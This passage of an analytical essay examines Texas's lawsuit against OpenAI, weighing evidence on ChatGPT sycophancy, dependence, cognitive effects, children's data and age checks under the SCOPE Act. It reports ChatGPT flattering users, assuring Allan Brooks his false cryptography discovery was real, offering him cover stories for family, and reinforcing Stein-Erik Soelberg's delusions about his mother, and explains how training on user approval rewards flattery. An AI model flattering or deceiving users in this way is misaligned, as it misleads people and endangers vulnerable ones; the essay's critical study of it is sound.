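Texas can reduce this conflict by distinguishing between uses of the data. A company can scan chats for threats to life without using them to train its models or keep users talking, and much of Florida's complaint is about those other uses. Some conflict would remain, because even scanning only for safety requires access to everyone's conversations.

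The ban on minors that Texas wants would not solve the problem either. It would have stopped applying to Van Rootselaar when she turned 18 in August 2025, two months after OpenAI closed her account and six months before the shooting.

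## Flattery, dependence and weakened thinking

Texas alleges that ChatGPT also harms ordinary users, who are neither suicidal nor planning violence. According to Bot Mutiny, Texas claims in its petition that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions and characteristics" to win users' trust and keep them talking. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports an allegation that ChatGPT is addictive to children. Paxton's press release, which Klibanoff quotes, adds that users have lost critical thinking skills.

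There is good evidence that ChatGPT flatters people. The evidence that it makes them dependent is mixed, and the evidence that it damages their ability to think is thin. Some of the research is about companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which play the part of a friend or partner, rather than general assistants like ChatGPT.

### What makes ChatGPT seem like a friend

The Florida Attorney General blames four features of ChatGPT's design. ChatGPT tends to agree with its user. It calls itself "I" and writes as though it had feelings, because a person would probably reply that way. Its memory feature, introduced in 2024, is on by default. Its replies tend to suggest where the conversation could go next. Bot Mutiny's account of the Texas petition includes only the human-like emotions, though Texas may well have copied the rest from Florida.

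All four features are useful in the right conversation. A maths tutor should remember that a pupil struggles with fractions, be friendly about it and suggest another exercise. But if a man believes his neighbours are spying on him, a chatbot that remembers this, agrees with him and offers to look for more signs could do more harm than one that starts afresh each time.

Whether ChatGPT misrepresents itself as having emotions depends on the reply. "I'm sorry to hear that" is a polite convention, and few adults would feel deceived by it. ChatGPT went much further when it told Adam Raine that it had seen everything about him and was still his friend. Florida also alleges that ChatGPT told another user it was nearing sentience, which suits a deceptive practices case better than warm replies do because it is a claim about what the product is.

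Florida cites a test in which people chatted with a human and with GPT-4.5, and more often took GPT-4.5 for the human. The test adds little to Florida's case, because people who open ChatGPT know they are talking to a machine. Florida's better argument is that some users, especially young ones, may believe the machine is aware.

Texas also has to support its claim about motive. Florida alleges that long conversations give OpenAI more training data and push users towards paid subscriptions. That is plausible, but OpenAI also pays for the computing power behind every reply, so a subscriber who chats all day is less profitable than one who pays the same fee and asks two questions a week. OpenAI's internal documents would be much better evidence of its motive.

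### How approval turns into flattery

OpenAI could have made its chatbot flattering without intending to. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it on people's judgements, for example by asking them to compare two replies or by collecting users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A second model learns to predict which replies people will like. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly, which teaches it to flatter if people like flattery.

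Even a mild preference can have a large effect. Suppose that people who see a flattering reply and a frank one prefer the flattering one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that the chatbot starts out giving the two replies equally often. In a standard version of this training, the chatbot's odds of flattering end up as people's odds raised to a power, and the power is larger the harder the developer trains for approval. With a power of ten, which is an invented value, the odds become

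1.5^10 ≈ 58.

The chatbot would then flatter about 98% of the time, even though people preferred the frank reply in 40% of the comparisons. Real developers also train for accuracy and other goals, which can limit flattery.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. One of the tests, detailed in a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts in which the community had ruled against the writer. On average, the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

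Cheng and colleagues also asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Half used a version made to be sycophantic, and half used one that was not. People who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training the chatbot on those ratings would therefore have made its advice worse.

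The experiment measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, not whether they apologised, but it is strong evidence that flattery can affect ordinary people's judgement. The 11 models came from OpenAI and several of its competitors, which counts against Florida's description of sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI designed to manipulate users. If many companies' models have the same fault, their shared training methods are a more likely cause than one company's plan. Even if flattery is a side effect of training, a company that knows about it can still mislead customers by advertising trustworthy advice.

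OpenAI knew by the spring of 2025 that ChatGPT could flatter users. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, and users soon shared examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In early May it explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it and the company had no specific test for sycophancy.

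The quick withdrawal is hard to reconcile with a plan to flatter users as much as possible. But OpenAI had given users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts, and it acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The withdrawal also did not solve the problem, since Allan Brooks had his long conversation about mathematics with ChatGPT in May.

### Allan Brooks and Stein-Erik Soelberg

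Brooks's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his own lawsuit against OpenAI describes him as a 48-year-old entrepreneur in Ontario, Canada, who started using ChatGPT in 2023 for emails and other work. The Florida Attorney General takes most of the rest of his story from the magazine Toronto Life.

Brooks had not finished high school. When he shared some thoughts about mathematics, ChatGPT told him that he was saying what the most advanced thinkers were "only beginning to whisper". It suggested applying his ideas to the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. It produced nonsensical computer code and predicted that he was close to understanding the nature of the universe and time travel. It also told him that he would need the paid version to develop the theory further, and he bought it immediately.

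Brooks had doubts, but when he asked whether ChatGPT was only playing a role, it answered, "No, I'm not role-playing—and you're not hallucinating this." It told him that he had broken modern cryptography and should warn government agencies. When they did not reply, it suggested that a security agency was probably watching him. It also offered him cover stories for his family. After several weeks he found out that none of it was true, and ChatGPT then agreed.

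The chatbot's answers to his doubts are the most damaging part. A user who asks whether something is real is checking, as OpenAI advises in its warning about mistakes, but he is checking with the same chatbot. The paid upgrade is also closer to ordinary consumer deception than anything else in Florida's account of sycophancy, because a false statement about his theory led him to spend money.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. These figures are more informative than a few shocking quotations because they describe the whole conversation. A comparison would make them more useful, since ChatGPT presumably also agrees with most people who want help with an email. Florida cites a Washington Post finding that ChatGPT says "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but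 this has the same problem, since "yes" is often the right answer.

In a much worse case, Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself in 2025. Florida alleges that he had told ChatGPT he suspected her of poisoning him, and that it told him he was not crazy. It allegedly said that symbols on a Chinese food receipt represented his mother and a demon. When she was annoyed that he had turned off a printer, ChatGPT compared her reaction to that of someone "protecting a surveillance asset". When he raised the idea of being together in the afterlife, it replied, "With you to the last breath and beyond."

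Florida says Soelberg himself raised the suspicion about poisoning, but the claim about symbols on the receipt seems to have come from ChatGPT. The distinction matters because people had delusions about their relatives long before chatbots existed, and some of them became violent. Florida says nothing about Soelberg's earlier mental health and cites no source for the quotations. If the quotations are accurate, ChatGPT strengthened a dangerous belief about his mother, but they don't establish whether he would have killed her without it.

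Florida also mentions Samuel Whittemore, who killed his wife in Maine in February 2026 after talking to ChatGPT for several hours a day and coming to believe that robots were taking over. Florida quotes none of ChatGPT's replies to him, so it is unclear whether they encouraged the belief or argued against it.

Bot Mutiny does not mention Brooks or Soelberg in its account of the Texas petition. Brooks would be an awkward example for Texas because he lives in Canada.

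Such conversations are a small share of ChatGPT's use, but they involve many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. OpenAI did not estimate how many of them had become ill because of ChatGPT. Many were probably ill already, but an agreeable chatbot is most dangerous for users like these.

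### Dependence and addiction

The best study of dependence on ChatGPT is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

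The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of using ChatGPT with three kinds of conversation. Participants used ordinary text, a neutral voice, or an "engaging" voice with a more expressive tone and more emotional content. They discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They also answered questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

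Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so later differences probably come from the version of the chatbot or the type of conversation. It does not help with the comparison between heavy and light users, because participants chose how long to chat.

| Comparison | Did researchers assign it at random? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Either voice, compared with text | Yes | Less loneliness and less dependence, for the same daily time |
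| Personal topics, compared with free choice | Yes | Slightly more loneliness but less dependence, for the same daily time |
| More minutes a day, compared with fewer | No | More loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less time with other people |
| The end of the four weeks, compared with the start | No, as everyone used a chatbot | Slightly less loneliness and slightly less time with other people |

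Florida reports only the third row. The finding is real, but loneliness may cause heavy use as well as the other way round. Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely each person was at the start, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week could still have become lonelier and then chatted more. The fourth row doesn't show that ChatGPT reduced loneliness either, because, as the researchers point out, a holiday or a change of season could have produced the same result.

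The experiment gives mixed support to the idea that human-like warmth makes people use chatbots more and depend on them. Participants chatted for an average of 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 4.35 by text. A warmer voice may therefore keep people talking, although people spent only about 11% longer with it than with the neutral one. But people with the engaging voice were less dependent than those who used text, the opposite of what Texas would expect.

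The comparison behind that result is no longer purely random, because the researchers compared people who spent the same amount of time chatting, and the voices had changed how long people chatted. The advantages of the voices also shrank or disappeared among heavy users. Text produced more empathetic replies than either voice.

Most participants were far from addicted. After a week, their average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. They averaged 5.32 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to ChatGPT for hours, or about children, since the participants' average age was almost 40. Florida nevertheless uses it to support its claims about addicted teenagers.

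Those claims rest mainly on a study from Drexel University, which Mohammad Namvarpour and colleagues published in April 2026. They analysed Reddit posts in which teenagers described their own overuse of chatbots. According to Florida, the posts showed all six signs that psychologists associate with behavioural addiction:

- the activity dominates the person's thoughts
- it changes their mood
- they need more of it over time
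- they feel bad without it
- it causes conflict with other people or duties
- they relapse after trying to stop.

Some teenagers wrote that they had lost sleep, fallen behind at school or damaged relationships.

These posts are good evidence that some teenagers have a serious problem and know it. They cannot show how many do, because teenagers who use a chatbot without any trouble have little reason to write about it, and a researcher cannot diagnose anyone by reading posts. Florida also does not say whether any one teenager showed all six signs or whether the signs appeared only across the posts as a group.

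The Drexel study is about companion chatbots, but Florida writes that teenagers are becoming attached to "AI such as ChatGPT". A companion chatbot may play a romantic partner or a favourite character for as long as the user likes, so evidence about it does not necessarily apply to ChatGPT, which many teenagers use for homework. Some teenagers do use ChatGPT as a companion, and the findings are more relevant to them.

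Texas takes its one-in-three figure for teenagers' social use of chatbots from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a Common Sense Media survey about AI companions. The survey has a similar problem, because it shows how many teenagers have tried AI companions but not how many are addicted. Florida adds that 72% of teenagers have used AI for companionship at least once, but that includes any who did so once out of curiosity. Florida also says that 33% of users have discussed something serious with AI instead of a person. If "users" means the 72%, that is about 24% of all teenagers (0.72 × 0.33).

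Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use ChatGPT or other AI for companionship. That may be sensible advice even without proof of addiction, since minors would give up little by following it. Florida also quotes an addiction specialist who says that attention from a chatbot triggers dopamine in the brain, but many harmless pleasures do the same.

OpenAI has published one figure about ChatGPT itself, an October 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. This is more relevant to Texas's case than a survey of companion chatbots. But OpenAI did not report the rate for minors, and it counted attachment, which is milder than addiction.

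### The essay experiment

Florida's main evidence of lost critical thinking is another MIT Media Lab study, this time of ChatGPT. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues divided 54 people into three groups of 18. Participants had 20 minutes to write an essay on a question such as whether we should always think before we speak. One group used ChatGPT, another used Google without AI answers, and the third had no tools. Everyone wore a cap of electrodes that recorded their brain's electrical activity.

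Each person wrote three essays under the same conditions, in sessions spread over several months. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without help and those who had written without help used ChatGPT.

The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly signals in different parts of the brain are linked. Its members also felt less ownership of their essays. When members of this group wrote without help in the fourth session, their connectivity rose, but not to the level of people who had worked unaided from the start.

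Florida writes that 83% of AI users could not remember a passage they had just written. That was 15 of 18 people, in the first session only. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 94%. By the third session, only 6 of the 18 still failed to quote correctly. One would not expect that improvement if ChatGPT were steadily damaging their memories.

A simpler explanation for the poor quoting is also possible, since people remember their own sentences better than sentences someone else wrote for them. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, add that reciting a sentence is a poor test of learning because understanding the argument matters more. Kosmyna's team asked participants about their arguments but did not report the answers.

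The comment also criticizes the study's statistics and reporting. A study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, roughly three times as many as this one had. The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings. If they used the usual 5% threshold and there were no real effects, about 50 of 1,000 tests would look significant by chance. They corrected for this in places, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell how consistently. The paper also reports one of its fourth-session results in opposite directions on different pages.

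Florida's statement that brain activity "was almost halved" goes beyond the data. The researchers counted connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another. As Stanković and colleagues explain, a group with fewer such connections does not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group seemed to have more of them than the group without tools. Nataliya Kosmyna herself said in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that greater connectivity is not necessarily good, since it can also mean a person is thinking inefficiently or feels overwhelmed.

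The fourth session matters most for Texas because it is the only one that tests for an effect after people stop using ChatGPT. It is also the weakest part of the study. The former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the experiment, while the comparison group had already practised three times. Everyone was also returning to a topic they had written about before. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, noted the further puzzle that people who switched to ChatGPT after working alone showed more connectivity, not less.

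Each participant in the ChatGPT group used it for about an hour in total over the first three sessions. That is very unlikely to be enough to cause the "cognitive atrophy" that Florida mentions. The experiment did not measure atrophy, and Kosmyna told Scientific American that it could not show whether habitual use changes how people think. The project's web page describes the findings as preliminary. The study does support the unsurprising claim that people engage less with an essay when a chatbot writes much of it.

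### Other evidence about thinking

Florida says a survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University corroborates the essay study and found that excessive AI use "leads to" weaker judgement. The passage Florida quotes says only that AI "can potentially" lead to long-term overreliance and weaker problem-solving. The survey asked office workers and other professionals how much effort they put into thinking when they used generative AI. Its title describes the reductions in effort as "self-reported". People may put in less effort because they trust AI too much, or because the task no longer needs it. The survey covers AI in general and did not test anyone's skills before and after using AI.

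In another study that Florida cites, students who researched a scientific controversy with ChatGPT gave weaker reasons for their recommendations than students who used a search engine. This suggests that ChatGPT can worsen people's reasoning on a task while they are using it, but it does not show that the students would reason worse later without it.

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) proposes a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students hand work to AI, become less able to do it themselves and then rely on AI more. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that this idea comes from a survey of 299 science and engineering students. The cycle is plausible, but a survey can't establish the order of events. Weak students may lean on AI because they already find the work hard. *PAUSE* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 666 people in which heavier AI users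 scored lower on critical thinking, and the same doubt applies to that result.

The most convincing evidence comes from a much larger study that *PAUSE* also describes. Researchers analysed 3.2 million interactions with an online tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI could solve for them. They also did worse on later questions that tested what they had retained. They answered these questions under supervision, so presumably without a chatbot.

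This study improves on the essay experiment by covering years of real schoolwork and measuring what students could do later. It also focuses on problems that AI can solve, which makes general explanations, such as pandemic disruption, less likely. However, it does not identify which students used ChatGPT and which used a competitor, so it is evidence about AI in general, even though the change followed ChatGPT's release.

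It also supports a different claim from the one in Paxton's press release. Students who skip practice fail to learn something, which is a serious harm if it happens to millions of them. Texas says users have "lost" critical thinking skills, which implies that people who could once think well no longer can. None of these studies followed adults long enough to show that.

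## Children's data, age checks and parental control

In a press release quoted by Klibanoff, Paxton accuses OpenAI of collecting minors' data "with no parental oversight". Texas says the company gathers and uses children's information without properly checking who is a child or whether a parent agrees. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the petition, Texas alleges that parents lack tools to limit the sharing and sale of this information, but not that OpenAI leaked or sold it. The lack of tools could break the SCOPE Act even if OpenAI never sold anything.

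When Paxton sued TikTok in 2024, he accused the company of sharing and selling minors' data to third parties, including advertisers and search engines, according to The Texas Tribune. He has not made a similar charge against OpenAI, so the privacy part of this case is narrower than it appears from the press release.

### What OpenAI does with a teenager's chats

A teenager who asks ChatGPT about a rash or a parent's drinking gives OpenAI the text of the conversation, any photos or files, and technical details such as the device's IP address. OpenAI keeps signed-in users' chats until they delete them, and then normally erases them within 30 days, with some exceptions. For several months in 2025, for example, a court order in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit forced the company to keep deleted chats.

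If a girl tells ChatGPT that she has an eating disorder, it may save that fact for later conversations. Deleting the chat does not delete the saved memory, so she has to delete that as well or turn memory off.

OpenAI also trains its models on chats from free and paid personal accounts by default. Users can turn this off, but doing so affects only later chats. They can also use a temporary chat, which OpenAI does not train on. Once a model has been trained on a chat, there is no practical way to remove the chat's influence.

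These defaults are mostly the same for minors. OpenAI's protections for teenagers mainly change ChatGPT's responses and do much less to limit the data the company keeps. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to their teenager's have been able to turn off memory and training, but a 15-year-old with no linked parent has to find the training setting alone. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026 and has promised not to show them to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts are under 18.

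### Whether the SCOPE Act covers ChatGPT

Texas legislators wrote the SCOPE Act in 2023 with social media in mind, which may be the biggest weakness of the state's second count. Under the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*, the duties Texas invokes apply only to a service that lets users interact socially with each other, create a public or semi-public profile, and post content that other users can see.

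Most people use ChatGPT for private conversations with a machine, but Texas can point to the group chats OpenAI added in November 2025 and to the store where users publish customised versions of ChatGPT. These features might satisfy all three conditions, though few people would call ChatGPT a social network because of them.

OpenAI can also claim an exemption. The Act does not apply to a service that mainly provides "content primarily generated or selected by the digital service provider" if its chat or comment features are incidental. This wording fits ChatGPT fairly well because its answers are the main product and group chats are an extra feature, though legislators were probably thinking of news and sports sites with comment sections.

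This argument is risky for both sides. If OpenAI says it generates ChatGPT's answers, it will find it harder to claim the protection that federal law gives companies for content provided by others. Texas weakens its claim that ChatGPT caused the harm if it replies that users create the content through their questions.

In December 2024, when Paxton's office announced investigations of the chatbot company Character.AI and 14 other companies, it said that the protections of the SCOPE Act and a second privacy law extend to minors' use of AI products. The Attorney General enforces the SCOPE Act, but a court may disagree with his interpretation. If a court rejects the SCOPE Act count, part of the complaint will survive, because Texas also pleads inadequate age verification under the DTPA.

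### Why it matters who is a "known minor"

Even if the Act covers ChatGPT, most of its duties protect only a "known minor", someone the company knows to be under 18. The Act treats the company as knowing this if the user registers an age under 18, or if a parent reports the child's age, successfully disputes the registered age, or otherwise acts as a parent under the Act.

A company could therefore avoid most of the Act by never asking anyone's age, so legislators also barred covered companies from letting anyone create an account without registering an age. But the law does not require the company to check it. A 12-year-old who claims to be 25 is not a known minor until a parent steps in, so the company can treat the child as an adult until then. The Florida Attorney General alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 use ChatGPT in that state. OpenAI's terms do not allow children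 that young, so those with accounts have presumably given a false age, and a law like this one would miss them.

The registration duty also applies only to accounts. Since April 2024 people have been able to use a basic version of ChatGPT without an account. OpenAI may know nothing about the age of a child who does this, and the SCOPE Act does not seem to require it to ask.

Texas's allegations match the law unevenly:

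| Duty under the SCOPE Act | What Texas alleges | How well the two match |
|---|---|---|
| Register a user's age before creating an account | Free ChatGPT has no age check, and the paid version asks for an age without verifying it | Poorly, since the duty is to ask and covers only accounts |
| Verify a parent's identity and relationship to the child | OpenAI does neither | Well |
| Give verified parents tools to supervise the child's use | The required tools are missing | Partly, since OpenAI offers some of them |
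| Not share, disclose or sell a known minor's data unless a verified parent allows it | Parents cannot limit sharing or sale | Poorly, since the Act already forbids both by default |

Texas's strongest claim in this area concerns how ChatGPT verifies parents. Radar Digital's *Texas sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that Texas specifically criticises this part of the parental controls in its petition. When parents and teenagers link their ChatGPT accounts, one sends an invitation and the other accepts it, so an older friend could pose as the parent. Texas made the same objection to TikTok's "family pairing", in which parents do not have to prove their identity and the teenager must consent.

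Two other duties might have suited Texas better than the ones in the table, but Bot Mutiny mentions neither. One is that a company may use a known minor's data only for the purpose for which it collected the data. A teenager types a question to get an answer, so training future models on it looks like a second purpose. OpenAI would reply that its privacy policy names training as one of its purposes. If a court accepted that, any company could escape the limit by listing more purposes in its privacy policy.

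The Act also bars companies from letting known minors make purchases without a verified parent's permission. If a 16-year-old gives her real age and then buys a ChatGPT subscription without that permission, the sale may violate the Act. Texas alleges that the paid version asks for users' ages, so OpenAI's records should show how often it has made such sales.

Violations of the SCOPE Act count as deceptive trade practices, and only the attorney general can seek penalties for them. The maximum under the DTPA is $10,000 per violation. If a court treated each affected child as one violation, a hypothetical 100,000 children would expose OpenAI to as much as $1 billion. The definition of a known minor could therefore matter more to OpenAI than anything else in this count.

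### Which parts of the Act are in force

Technology companies and free-speech groups have challenged the Act since before it took effect on 1 September 2024. Two trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and NetChoice, sued in July 2024. The student group Students Engaged in Advancing Texas and several other plaintiffs filed a second lawsuit that August. A federal district court blocked parts of the Act in August 2024 and more of it in February 2025.

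The federal appeals court that covers Texas, the Fifth Circuit, ruled on both cases on 24 July 2026. Douglas (2026), in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, wrote the majority opinion, which had these effects:

| Part of the Act | Result |
|---|---|
| Age registration | In force, as no court had blocked it |
| Parent verification, parental tools and limits on sharing or selling data | In force, as no court had blocked them |
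| Ban on targeted advertising to known minors, and limits on advertising unlawful products to them | The appeals court threw out the block because the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to be harmed |
| Age verification for services with more than a third obscene or harmful material | The appeals court threw out the block, since the Supreme Court had upheld a similar law in 2025 |
| Filtering of content that promotes suicide, drug abuse and other harms | Still blocked |

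On 28 August, Texas asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, according to MLex's *Texas asks US appeals court to revisit challenge to SCOPE Act* (2026). Such a ruling normally takes formal effect only after the court has dealt with a request like this, so the two blocks it threw out may have stayed in place longer. This does not stop Texas from using the duties it invokes against OpenAI, because those were never blocked.

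Of the Act's requirements, the filtering duty is the most relevant to the deaths. It requires a strategy to keep known minors away from content that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" suicide or self-harm. If the Act covers ChatGPT, this duty addresses the kind of failure that Adam Raine's family alleges, although Raine lived in California and the Texas law did not protect him.

The appeals court blocked the filtering duty because of Section 230, a federal law that shields internet companies from liability for what other people post. Judge Douglas reasoned that a duty to filter posts treats the company as their publisher. Judge James Ho disagreed, arguing that a company's choice of what to show a child is its own speech. Both judges were discussing posts written by users, but ChatGPT writes its own answers, so the majority's reasoning does not obviously protect OpenAI. Texas may have left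 the filtering duty out of its lawsuit to avoid a long argument over a blocked provision, but the claim would have had a better chance against a chatbot than against Instagram.

### Whether free ChatGPT still had "no gatekeeping"

Texas repeats a sentence from Florida's June 2026 lawsuit claiming that free ChatGPT has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever". The claim was already too broad when Florida sued, because OpenAI had introduced age prediction for personal accounts, including free ones, that January.

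ChatGPT's age-prediction system considers the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active and how they use ChatGPT over time. If it predicts that the user is under 18, or is not confident either way, ChatGPT switches to its teenage settings. These limit graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, depictions of self-harm and content that promotes extreme dieting. An adult given these settings by mistake can restore the normal version by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, a company that checks ages for OpenAI.

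This system is a form of gatekeeping, but Texas can fairly say that it doesn't verify age, because a minor it mistakes for an adult never has to prove their age. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI may have improved it since, but nobody outside the company can check without access to its tests. *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports that several state attorneys general are demanding internal documents about minors' safety and OpenAI's handling of consumer data. Those documents could include a current error rate.

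The allegation is more accurate for people without an account. Age prediction relies on months of behaviour, and there is little data on a visitor who types one question and leaves. Such a visitor also has no saved history or memory, so a long relationship like Raine's is less likely, but a single bad answer about drugs can still do harm.

By October 2026, the sentence was probably true of free ChatGPT used without an account and false of free accounts. Texas could easily have limited the claim to use without an account. Because it didn't, OpenAI can easily show the court that the state copied an outdated description.

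The SCOPE Act does not settle whether OpenAI "knows" that a user is a minor when its age-prediction system estimates that the user is probably 14. The Act lists what a user or a parent can do to make a child a known minor, and a software estimate isn't on the list. But a company that has already switched someone to its teenage settings will struggle to argue that it didn't know the person was a minor. If courts treated every prediction as knowledge, OpenAI would owe parental tools and data limits to far more children, and would also have a reason to make its system flag fewer users as minors.

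### What parents can and cannot do

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, turn off voice conversations and image generation, and change the memory and training settings. OpenAI may also notify the parent if its systems and reviewers find signs that the teenager is in acute distress. Parents cannot read the chats. Teenagers can unlink their accounts, but OpenAI then notifies the parent.

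Florida's lawyers cite OpenAI's web page about its parental controls in the first footnote of their complaint and answer it with the words "Not so." According to Radar Digital, Texas argues that the controls do not let parents supervise their children's use and privacy settings as the law requires.

The law requires more than OpenAI offered at launch. Parents must be able to monitor and limit how much time a child spends on the service. Blocking certain hours partly limits use, but it does not show a parent whether the child spent ten minutes or four hours on ChatGPT after school. The Act also contains no requirement that a minor agree to supervision, whereas OpenAI's controls work only if the teenager accepts and keeps the link, which makes them weakest for a teenager who wants to hide something.

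The Act may go too far for a chatbot in letting a verified parent ask to review and download any personal information the company holds about the child. On a social network that might mean a profile and some posts, but on ChatGPT it could plausibly include every question the child has asked. Raine's parents might have discovered his plans this way. But a teenager who asks ChatGPT what to do about a violent father could be in danger if that father can download the conversation. The notices about acute distress are a reasonable compromise, provided that OpenAI detects distress reliably and sends the notices quickly.

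In its reply to the eight states that sued earlier in October, OpenAI pointed to these controls but acknowledged that no safety system is perfect.

### What stricter age checks would cost

To protect children's data, a company must first find out who is a child, and the most reliable methods require more data. A birth date reveals little about a user but is easy to fake. Age prediction requires OpenAI to analyse how people behave. An identity document establishes age in most cases, but it usually includes a name, an address and a photograph, which someone could link to the person's most private questions.

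An invented example shows who would have to provide the extra data. Suppose ten million Texans use ChatGPT, one million of them minors. Suppose also that age prediction mistakes 12% of the minors for adults (the figure from the Journal) and an assumed 5% of the adults for minors.

| Method | Minors treated as adults | Adults who need to prove their age |
|---|---|---|
| Age prediction, with proof only for adults it misjudges | 120,000 | 450,000 |
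| Proof of age from every adult | Few, apart from those who borrow or fake a document | 9,000,000 |

Moving to the second method would keep up to 120,000 more minors out of the adult version and require another 8,550,000 adults to prove their age, or about 71 for each of those minors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much safer the teenage settings are and what happens to the documents used as proof.

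Identity documents collected for age checks can be stolen. In October 2025, the messaging company Discord disclosed that hackers who attacked an outside contractor may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of these users had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. Texas has since sued Discord as well (The Texas Tribune, 2026) and wants the company to verify the age of all its users.

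OpenAI could reduce this risk by having another company check the document, delete it and report only that the user is over 18. App stores could do something similar for many apps at once. A separate Texas law, the App Store Accountability Act, requires them to verify ages and get parents' consent before minors download apps. A district court blocked that law in December 2025, but Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Block on Texas Age Requirements for Apps* (2026) reported in May that the Fifth Circuit had let it take effect for the time being. Students Engaged in Advancing Texas (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to restore the block. If the law was still in effect in October, ChatGPT's phone app, but not its website, had an age check in Texas that the sentence in the state's petition against OpenAI doesn't account for.

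The ban on minors that Texas requests would probably burden adults the most. To enforce it strictly, OpenAI would have to end anonymous use in Texas and ask every adult user there for proof of age. It could rely on age prediction instead, but at a 12% error rate, roughly one minor in eight would get through. The minors easiest to exclude would be those who had given their real age or whose parents had linked their accounts. Some of them would move to another chatbot with fewer protections.

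Courts might also object to the burden that age checks place on adults. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2025) compared the app store law to requiring every bookstore to check the age of every customer at the door. The Supreme Court has allowed age checks for pornographic websites, but that precedent may not apply to ChatGPT, because most of what adults ask it is suitable for a 16-year-old.

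The ban is also an odd remedy for a violation of the SCOPE Act, which is based on the assumption that minors will use online services and gives their parents the power to supervise them. A ban would take the decision about whether a child uses ChatGPT away from parents, including those who have set up the controls and want their child to have help with algebra. An order requiring OpenAI to verify parents, stop training on known minors' chats by default and add the missing tools would fit the alleged violations much better, and would require almost nothing of adults who aren't parents.

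## The objection that users are responsible

The main objection to suits like Texas's starts from the fact that people, not ChatGPT, carried out the harmful acts. Sam Nelson took the drugs that killed him, and a gunman opened fire at Florida State University. ChatGPT is a general tool that hundreds of millions of people use for things like homework and recipes. A few of them chose to hurt themselves or others, often after asking for facts they could have found elsewhere, and OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT that way. Nobody sues a library over what a reader does with a chemistry book. If OpenAI were liable for every such choice, it would make ChatGPT refuse many questions from people with good reasons for asking.

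Named critics of the Texas suit are hard to find, but parallel suits have drawn the same objection. *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026), the libertarian magazine Reason's response to Vandana Joshi's lawsuit over the shooting, objects to a journalist's claim that ChatGPT "advised" the gunman. It argues that ChatGPT gave neutral information in reply to questions "not obviously asked with murderous intent". OpenAI went further in the Raine case and blamed the boy's actions on his own misuse of the platform, according to Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025).

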